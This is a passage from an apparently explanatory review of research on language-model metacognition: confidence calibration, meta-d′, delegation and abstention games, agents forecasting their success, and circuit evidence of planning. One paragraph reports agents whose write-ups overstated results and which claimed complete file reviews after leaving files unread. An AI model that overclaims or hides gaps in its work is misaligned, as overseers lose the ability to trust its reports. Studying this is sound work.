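Cleo does well on all three measures, so switching from the correlation to the type-2 curve doesn't remove the problem. As in the animal tests, researchers have to compare answers of similar difficulty or adjust for difficulty statistically. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an area under the curve of about 0.87. The model's confidence still tracked correctness after adjusting for difficulty, so the model was probably doing more than Cleo does. Its confidence fell by about five points when information was missing, but did not fall measurably when the information conflicted.

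### Meta-d′

The area under the curve also depends on how good the subject is at the task. A subject with better evidence about a question usually has better evidence about whether its answer is right, so two subjects who monitor themselves equally well can have different areas because one finds the task easier.

For tasks with two possible answers, signal detection theory measures performance with d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a model has to label sentences as spoken or written. It labels 84 per cent of the written sentences and 16 per cent of the spoken ones as written. A function called z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, here about +1 and −1. The difference between these two values is d′, here about 2. A model that labelled both kinds of sentence as written equally often would have a d′ of 0.

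Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual d′, so a meta-d′ of 1.5 and a d′ of 2 give an M-ratio of 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject picks up more evidence after answering.

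In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three tasks of this kind to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were informative but always fell short of the ideal.

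The correction made a difference. GPT-5's M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while its area under the type-2 curve rose and fell with d′. In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite verdicts: Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences, but a smaller area. Someone who looked only at the area would have picked the wrong model as the better judge of itself. (Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether any of this is genuine self-monitoring.)

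Meta-d′ does not suit open questions, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", because they have no fixed pair of answers from which to calculate d′. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that applying the method to them anyway yields an M-ratio near 1 almost regardless of how well the model monitors itself. Cacioli instead measures the fraction by which a model's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small open models answering trivia questions, this fraction ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. The most accurate model had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate model had the most informative.

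The evidence that models with more knowledge are worse at judging themselves is weak. Earlier versions of Cacioli's study reported a perfect inverse relationship between knowledge and self-judgement, but the automatic marker had missed 53 per cent of one model's right answers because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected marks, the relationship weakened on the trivia questions and vanished on a second set. Four models are also too few to establish a trend. Marking errors can distort any type-2 measure, since a right answer marked wrong counts as a failure of self-knowledge if the model was rightly confident in it.

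### Three sources of confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a classic 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, found that large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. The models could also judge fairly well whether their own answers were correct. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, which the paper calls P(IK), for "probability that I know".

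*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training GPT-4 on human feedback made its answer probabilities less well calibrated, perhaps because the systems that score answers during such training give higher scores to confident ones. Most people now use models trained this way. When researchers ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers, the models are mostly overconfident.

Researchers can get a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, from a rating it states, or from a probe trained on its activations. These can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, so if a model is certain of a fact but could phrase it in several ways, each phrasing may have a modest probability. Cacioli regards token probability as a measure of fluency that happens to carry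 information about correctness. Ackerman found that on hard questions, token probability gave an area under the ROC curve of only 0.5 to 0.75.

A model generates its confidence rating as text, so the rating also reflects the model's habits in generating text. Cacioli cites a finding that over 78 per cent of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d′ to compare rating scales for this reason.

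A probe can find information about correctness that the model's words and confidence rating don't convey, because researchers train it on right and wrong answers. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a method based on internal representations reached an area of 0.72 on Python tasks with a Qwen coding model, compared with 0.51 for token probabilities. But a good probe shows only that the information exists inside the model, which may not use it when asked how sure it is.

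None of the three is always best. Hathidara studied a small Qwen agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. Before training, the agent's token probabilities predicted its success better than its stated confidence did. After the agent was trained on its stated confidence, stated confidence became the better predictor, partly because the token probabilities had become highest on the steps that led to failure.

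Stated confidence also depends on what the model has just read. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model answer a question, receive advice from another model and then answer again. The researchers controlled whether the model could see its first answer. When it could, it was more confident in that answer and less likely to change it. Seeing the answer gave it little new evidence about the question, so the extra confidence was probably unjustified. The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, compared with advice that agreed. These two effects help explain why the same model can seem stubborn in one conversation and give way at the first objection in another.

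### Better reasoning and worse self-assessment

Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sha and others in which long chains of thought improved models' answers but made their confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones had a similar drawback.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer they had given. The reasoning version of one Qwen model ranked fourth for accuracy but eighteenth for withdrawing wrong answers rather than right ones. The version without extended reasoning ranked twelfth for accuracy and fourth for withdrawal. Each model took the tests only once, so the exact ranks may not be reliable, but the gap is large.

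One possible reason is that reasoning toward a conclusion makes a model confident in it, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Ackerman noticed that when models answered in thinking mode, their token probabilities had so little spread that they could hardly be related to the models' choices.

On tasks with several correct solutions, however, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with longer chains of thought were less overconfident and lowered their confidence as the tasks got harder. The two results are compatible because a model that lowers all its ratings by the right amount becomes better calibrated without getting better at spotting its own errors.

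### Forecasting success on longer tasks

An agent may spend hours on a task, searching, writing code and running tests. Asking it whether it will succeed is closer to asking about a plan than asking whether its one-sentence answer to a quiz question is right, because the outcome depends on what the agent is going to do. Researchers have asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after the work.

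Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models showed an improving trend. For these short tasks, the researchers had to switch off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the problem while forecasting.

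*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder programming tasks. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged a 99 per cent chance of success, but it succeeded on only 22 per cent of the tasks. Forecasts that high leave almost no room to distinguish one task from another. GPT and Claude distinguished between tasks somewhat better, with areas of 0.62 and 0.64.

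Kaddour and colleagues questioned a fresh copy of the model instead of the agent that did the work. They gave the copy the agent's task, and later its progress or its finished code. The copy had none of the activations from the original run, so the experiment tests how well a model reviews work like its own and can't show whether the working agent had better information about itself.

Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to forecast its success after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each problem. The final forecast was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten models. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

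In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, the fresh copies usually became less confident as they saw more of the work. Claude's average forecast fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27 per cent. The forecasts fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether the difference arose from watching the work rather than doing it. More information did not reliably improve the forecasts in either study.

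Confidence rose again once the code was finished. The copies that reviewed it put GPT's chance of success at 73 per cent on average, when it had succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks. The estimate for Gemini was 77 per cent against an actual 22, and for Claude 61 per cent against 27. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT's fell equally for good and bad code, so calibration improved but sensitivity did not. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad code, though the samples were too small to be sure.

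Models from later in 2026 err in different directions. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild computer programs from scratch and then score their own work without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving itself more than 90 per cent for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, but it greatly overrated some failures. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70 per cent when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

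Agents are also poor at predicting how long they will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to forecast their times on 222 tasks. Most forecasts were too long, and they were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Optimism alone can't explain Sol's errors, because it overestimated both how long it would take and, on the rebuilding tasks, how well it had done.

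The agents seemed much better at saying how long a finished task had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7 per cent. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record, along with Sol's hidden reasoning, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five. The agents had mostly been working out the time from the record of their work, which an outsider could also do.

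Written reports, like confidence ratings, can overstate success. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated these results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested something easier to check, whether agents had read every file they were asked to review. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. This is not necessarily a failure of monitoring, because an agent could register that it had skipped a file and still not say so.

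### When the plan changes

Results are more favourable for agents that search the web for answers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence stated at the last step separated successes from failures well, with an average area of 0.85, and did better than token probabilities. Halfway through the tasks, no measure they tried had an average area above 0.60. Perhaps final confidence worked better here than in the programming studies because an agent that finds a page confirming its answer has good evidence of success, while code can look right and still fail.

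Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of runs included at least one change, and the average was more than eight. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent as it tried one search after another, then rose to 85 when it combined the clues and found the right man. The early ratings were of little use as forecasts of the outcome, though they may have been reasonable judgements of searches that the agent was about to abandon.

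An agent can also forecast well without knowing much about its current attempt. Hathidara trained a small agent to predict at each step whether it would eventually succeed, and its stated confidence became much more informative. But in two of three simulated environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well. Like Cleo, the trained agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard. It could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

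A model's confidence in its final answers can become better calibrated even while its written reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after its developers trained it on another model's reasoning. The model's accuracy, calibration error and Brier score all improved, but more of the steps it wrote out contained factual errors.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence rating may not reveal which plan an AI system has chosen. Suppose a coding agent has settled on one of two ways to fix a bug, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, it will report 70 per cent whichever fix it has chosen, so its overseer cannot use the rating to predict which one it will try.

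## Letting models decline, delegate or change an answer

A language model can claim any level of confidence without penalty, and it has learned from human writing how confident and doubtful people sound. Ackerman therefore designed two tests that measure models' choices instead of their self-reports. As in the animal experiments, each choice affects a score, and a model should score better if it can use information about its own state. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, the model has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see.

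Such choices are easiest to interpret when the payoffs are explicit. The benchmark *MIRROR* (2026) includes a test in which a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and skipping earns 1. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) points on average, so answering and skipping are worth the same when p is one half. In the Delegate Game, the break-even point is the teammate's accuracy, which the model must estimate from a record of past answers.

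### The Delegate Game

Ackerman first gives the model every question on its own. This baseline test shows which questions the model gets right without help and, where available, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The questions are 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also converts each set to the other's format to test whether seeing the possible answers makes a difference.

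The game prompt opens with 50 other questions from the same set. It includes the model's answers to them, without marking them right or wrong. It also shows whether an imaginary teammate got each question right, but not what the teammate answered. The model then sees a new question and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

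Suppose the teammate got 60 per cent of the earlier questions right, and the model can answer half of the new ones correctly but would get the rest wrong. If it answers the half it would get right and delegates the others, the team will get 80 per cent right, more than either player would alone. If it delegates half the questions at random, the team will get only 55 per cent right.

To see how closely real models approach this, Ackerman calculates the partial correlation between whether a model got a question right in the baseline test and whether it chose to answer that question in the game. A partial correlation is the relationship that remains between two things after removing what other variables explain. Here, those variables describe how hard a question looks, and include its subject, its length, people's ratings of its difficulty (for the science questions) and, for some models, the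 model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The highest score across 17 models and four question sets was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the model answered exactly the questions it could get right. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. Newer models generally did better. Scores did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions.

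This measure probably underestimates how much models use their own confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also compares delegation with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the possible answers in the baseline test. With four options, entropy is highest when the model gives each one 25 per cent, and low when it gives one of them 97 per cent. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

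Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored well below that level.

Unstable answers may be part of the problem. When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30 per cent of the time. A model that accurately judged its chances of being right under one prompt might therefore have misjudged them under the other.

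Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions when the prompt didn't forbid it. It cited a score for its own earlier answers, although the prompt gave no information about how many were right. In one explanation it claimed 22 per cent and delegated, and in another it claimed 64 per cent and answered the question itself. These scores look like confabulations, which supports Ackerman's decision to study models' choices instead of their self-reports.

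### Difficulty cues

A model could also delegate sensibly just by recognising questions that look hard, much as the dolphin in the tone experiment may have learned to avoid certain pitches. The models in the Delegate Game clearly used such cues, often badly. For nearly 30 per cent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more of the questions they had done better on. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Surface features often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own baseline results did.

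Ackerman mainly replies that the partial correlations remain after controlling for these surface features. Having a teammate also seems to reduce models' reliance on them. In a simpler Pass Game with no teammate, a model could skip a question or answer it and gain or lose one point. Models' choices depended more on how hard the questions looked than they did in the Delegate Game. Most models' stated confidence also depended more on surface features than their delegation did. But Ackerman accepts that the Delegate Game only reduces the influence of cues, and that the controls may have missed some.

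Developers might also have trained models to recognise the kinds of question they are bad at. Ackerman thinks this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models from several developers succeed, and they do just as well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for.

The controls mostly measure how hard questions are for people, though, and some questions may be hard for language models in general. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites evidence that such shared difficulty drives models' confidence, and that much of the information a model's activations contain about its correctness is shared with other models. It would be useful to check whether one model's baseline results predict another model's delegation as well as that model's own results do. If so, the choices would show that models use information about the questions,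 but not that they have privileged access to anything.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, controlled for difficulty more directly. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. Then they asked the questions again and added the option to abstain. To measure difficulty, they had GPT-4o answer each question 20 more times with the options shuffled. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of difficulty, question wording, or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. Three other models gave similar results.

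This is good evidence that abstention depends on more than difficulty cues, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o abstained well. The model abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, yet was right on only 69.1 per cent of those it answered, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, so simply rejecting the least confident answers should have raised its accuracy much more.

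### Competition between answering and delegating

In the Delegate Game, the symbol for delegating competes with the possible answers to be the next token. Suppose a model gives the symbol 28 per cent on every question. On a question it can answer, it might give option B 69 per cent and each of the other options 1 per cent, so it answers B. On a question it can't answer, it might give each of the four options 18 per cent, so it delegates. The symbol was equally probable on both questions, so the model delegated the right one without detecting that it was unsure.

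Ackerman tested this explanation by splitting the game into two steps. The model first output only a decision to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. A selection of models that had done well in the original game still tended to delegate questions on which their baseline entropy was high, although the effect was smaller. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from competition between tokens, but probably not all of it.

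The two-step version resembles the experiment in which monkeys had to accept or decline a memory test before seeing the pictures. But it is a weaker control, because the model can already see the question and may work out an answer internally before deciding. It also does not address Carruthers's objection to the animal experiments, that a subject can act on its uncertainty without representing it.

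Kumaran and colleagues went further by steering the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, towards high or low confidence. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 7.0 per cent when they raised its confidence and 66.5 per cent when they lowered it. They conclude that confidence causally affects whether models answer or abstain.

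The effect is impressively large, but it is hard to interpret because of how the steering vectors were built. They came from comparing trials in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with trials in which that preference was slight. The vectors may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, adding them would change how often the model abstained even if its confidence in its answers stayed the same.

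In a separate run, they also asked the models to say in words how confident they were. These ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although they were worse at identifying right answers. This suggests that abstention depends on more than how strongly the model favours one answer over the others.

### Reluctance and response habits

Some models in the Delegate Game were biased towards answering questions themselves, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Ackerman found this bias in OpenAI's models almost every time, and suspects that it comes from training on human feedback. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same work, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. The pattern was much the same without a teammate, so misjudging the teammate's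 ability probably didn't cause it.

A constant reluctance to delegate cannot explain why a model delegates some questions and answers others. It therefore explains the positive results poorly, but it could explain some of the negative ones, just as tolerance of risk may explain why capuchins rarely opted out.

Such habits can be strong. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) offered open models free help from an expert that the prompt described as always correct. The best policy was to ask for help every time, but the models answered between 19 and 96 per cent of the questions themselves, depending on the model and the task. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models can also make the opposite mistake, asking for help when doing so is certain to lower their score.

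In their main experiment, Saxena and Upadhyay stopped a model at the end of its written reasoning, inserted a sentence saying that it did or did not feel confident in its answer, and let it continue. Nine open models delegated more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But the changes were only 2 points better than chance at targeting the questions where the model needed help. Without any inserted sentence, the models delegated slightly more often on questions they would get wrong, by a median of 5.6 points.

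The models acted on a statement of doubt whether or not the doubt was justified. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is control without accurate monitoring. A model that reasons in writing could therefore be responding to phrases in its own text, which an overseer can also read.

The way researchers offer the choice also has a large effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several examples. In one study, an instruction to abstain had more effect on how often models abstained than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. In another, RiskEval, abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. Applying a cut-off to the models' stated confidence afterwards would have improved their scores, so their ratings contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

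Sometimes a model's choice hardly depends on the stakes. In a betting task in *CogBattery* (2026), 37 models always made the same bet. One, Gemma 3 27B, was right 86.7 per cent of the time but always bet low. The researchers then tested 51 models both with the original letters for the high and low bets and with the letters swapped. Thirty chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, and only seven mostly switched letters to follow the amount. Many models that had seemed to prefer the low bet apparently preferred the letter assigned to it.

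### An animal task and a battery of tests

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original animal experiments. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The systems had to learn to tell two stimuli apart. They were rewarded for correct choices and punished for wrong ones, but could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the stimuli became more alike, and found some limited evidence that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

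Hampton's objection about the dolphin would apply even to a clear result on this measure, because a system could learn to avoid similar pairs. Reinforcement-learning agents are especially suited to this because they are trained by learning which actions bring rewards in which situations.

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has 524 questions in six areas, ranging from learning invented words to comparing numbers. In the first five areas, the model answers each question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli's main measure is the percentage of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points.

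Eight of the 20 models scored at least 15 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39.4. Four Gemini models and a Qwen reasoning model kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. On six deliberately misleading questions, 17 of the models got every answer wrong but kept and bet on all of them.

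These scores are hard to compare because the choice to withdraw had no effect on a model's task score. A model that is usually right may have no reason to withdraw, and Cacioli acknowledges that the choices may reflect a model's response style as much as its monitoring. The averages also hide large differences, such as Sonnet 4.6's scores of 8.3 points on learning and 93.0 on comparing numbers. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and selective withdrawal as largely inverted, but the correlation between the two measures was 0.16, which suggests they are nearly unrelated.

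The sixth area did attach consequences to the choice. Before each question, a model chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6 per cent of these questions directly, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring that fails to guide behaviour. But a hint could only raise a model's expected credit if the model had less than an even chance of being right without it. Sonnet earned 91 per cent of the available credit, so answering almost everything directly was close to the best policy.

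### Tests on newer models

Ackerman's published results for the two games cover models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Their trend suggests that newer models would do better, but a later test gives some reason for caution. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including some from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, on a game about who knows what.

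The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers. If its character leaves before the others, someone may move an object without its knowledge. When the model has to say what is in a container, it can first ask a teammate who knows. A right answer earns one point, and asking loses half a point. The model should ask when its character left early and answer without asking when its character saw everything.

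Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at this, although the best models judged what a teammate knew as well as people did. The problem also appeared when Ackerman asked six models about the characters' knowledge instead of having them choose an action. They were right 95 per cent of the time about the teammate and 61.5 per cent about themselves. With written reasoning, some models reached the human level.

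Unlike the Delegate Game, this test doesn't require the model to use any information about its own confidence. Everything it needs is in the story, so an outsider could work out the right choice too. The results still show that a model can fail to recognise its own ignorance while correctly tracking someone else's. They also show how much written reasoning can help, which matters because most current models write out their reasoning before answering hard questions.

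### The Second Chance Game

Of the tests of this kind, the Second Chance Game comes closest to asking a model what it is about to say. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model cannot see its previous answer, which may have been right. To be sure of giving a different answer, it has to work out what it would normally say and say something else.

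Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. To allow for this, Ackerman also runs a neutral version, telling the model that its response was lost and asking it to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers over the neutral version, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the game, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5.

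A model could raise its score without knowing what it would have said. It could choose at random, choose an answer that looks implausible, or make its choices noisier. Ackerman uses three checks to distinguish these strategies from self-modelling, which is the ability to anticipate one's own answer:

- On questions the model got wrong in the baseline test, a model that chooses at random should be right no more often than chance. Nearly all the models did better than that.
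- When a model changes its answer, one that avoids its first choice should often move to its second choice, meaning the option that had the next highest probability in the baseline test. A model that picks implausible answers should not.
- A model that adds noise should spread its probabilities more evenly in the game, so its entropy should rise.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports figures for four models. SimpleMC is the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. With three options left after the first choice, a random guess would match the second choice about 33 per cent of the time.

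| Model | Moved to second choice, GPQA | Moved to second choice, SimpleMC | Change in entropy, GPQA | Change in entropy, SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

All four models moved to their second choice much more often than chance. Entropy rose for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, so they may have changed some answers by adding noise. This doesn't rule out self-modelling, since the odd situation might have confused them. In the full results, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both question sets.

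Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman points out that a person who could anticipate their answer would fail to change it only when they weren't sure what they would say. Even if they then guessed among four options, they would change it 75 per cent of the time. Every model fell well short of that rate. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about, whereas a model that anticipated its answers should avoid the certain ones most easily.

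One explanation is that the feedback makes the leading answer somewhat less likely, so the model would switch to its second choice only when the lead was small. The model would still have to compute the answer it would otherwise give, but it would not have to represent that answer as its own. It might also assume that its earlier answer was the one most models would give, a guess that an outsider could make too.

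Grok 3's behaviour suggests that working out an answer and avoiding it are separate abilities. When it delegated a question in the Delegate Game, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, and on factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. Yet in the Second Chance Game, it changed its answers to the same questions no more often than in the neutral version. The pattern of success across models also differed between the two games, so Ackerman treats confidence and self-modelling as distinct skills. He compares the difference to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when we know that we know the word but can't recall it.

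When GPT-4.1 avoids repeating option B, it has probably worked out internally that it would have chosen B. But it may have done so only because the prompt asked for something different, and a one-letter answer has no earlier words that a plan could shape. The game therefore tests whether a model knows its upcoming output, and does not show whether it can detect a latent plan it has already formed.

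## Finding out what a model has planned

Researchers can test a model's reported confidence by comparing its answers with known correct ones, but they have no equivalent record of what a model has planned. To check a model's report about a plan, they need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says or goes on to write, and they have to look for it in the model's activations.

### Why decoding is not enough

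The obvious method is to train a probe to predict words that the model hasn't written yet. These predictions are often right, but output can be predictable without a plan, as when a model counts in twos. The probe may also be predicting later words from traces of the text so far, as an attentive reader could.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, checked for this in 2,000 stories written by four open models. They sorted the events in each story by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes trained on the activations at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based on how common each type was overall. The researchers also trained predictors on only the text up to the same point, and the probes reliably beat these only for the next event.

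Even when a probe predicts a model's plan better than the text alone does, the model may not be using the information the probe finds. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the model's internal representation and see whether its behavior changes.

### The accountant circuit

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a latent plan must cause a later word (forward planning) and shape the words before it (backward planning). For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a plan to say "accountant" must cause the model to write that word and to choose "an" before it.

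The representation is hard to find because a single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate parts of the model with a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and ideally each responds to one recognisable concept. Hanna and Ameisen then traced how strongly each feature raised the activity of others, through to the output, which produced a map that researchers call a circuit.

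In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features for "accountant" became active at the word "is". They activated other features that influence the choice between "a" and "an", which made "an" more likely. The accountant features respond to the word in all sorts of text, not only when the model is planning to write it, so their activation alone doesn't show whether the model planned to write "accountant" or was only representing the subject.

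Hanna and Ameisen tested the circuit by changing the strength of its planning features. When they set the features to zero (ablation) on prompts a model had got right, the correct article became less likely. They also multiplied the features by five on prompts it had got wrong, which made the correct article much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Both interventions had an effect almost only where the correct article was "an". A model can write "a" by default because it is much more common, so a correct "a" before "biologist" is poor evidence of a plan.

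The accountant features may simply push the model towards "an" because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through the intermediate features. Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also chose "is" to agree with the number in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase the models are unlikely to treat as a single word.

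The ability improved with model size. The versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion versions did progressively better, and the 14-billion version wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. In these middle-sized models, far fewer planning features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Boosting those features helped, so the mechanism seems to have been present before it was strong enough to be reliable.

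### Rhyming couplets

The accountant test can't show whether a model plans a whole line, because an article comes just before its noun. Rhyming verse can show this, and it also supplied the first causal evidence of planning in a language model, which inspired Hanna and Ameisen's definition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

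Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed as well. In the original line, which compared hunger to a rabbit, the rabbit features had helped produce the word "like" by promoting features for comparisons. The model didn't need a comparison to describe hunger as a habit.

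Steering these features affected the rhyme only when it was done at the line break. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, often rearranging the line to do so. In a couplet about boxes of books, for example, the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

This is strong evidence that Claude planned the carrot couplet, but weaker evidence about how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or their tools had missed the plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

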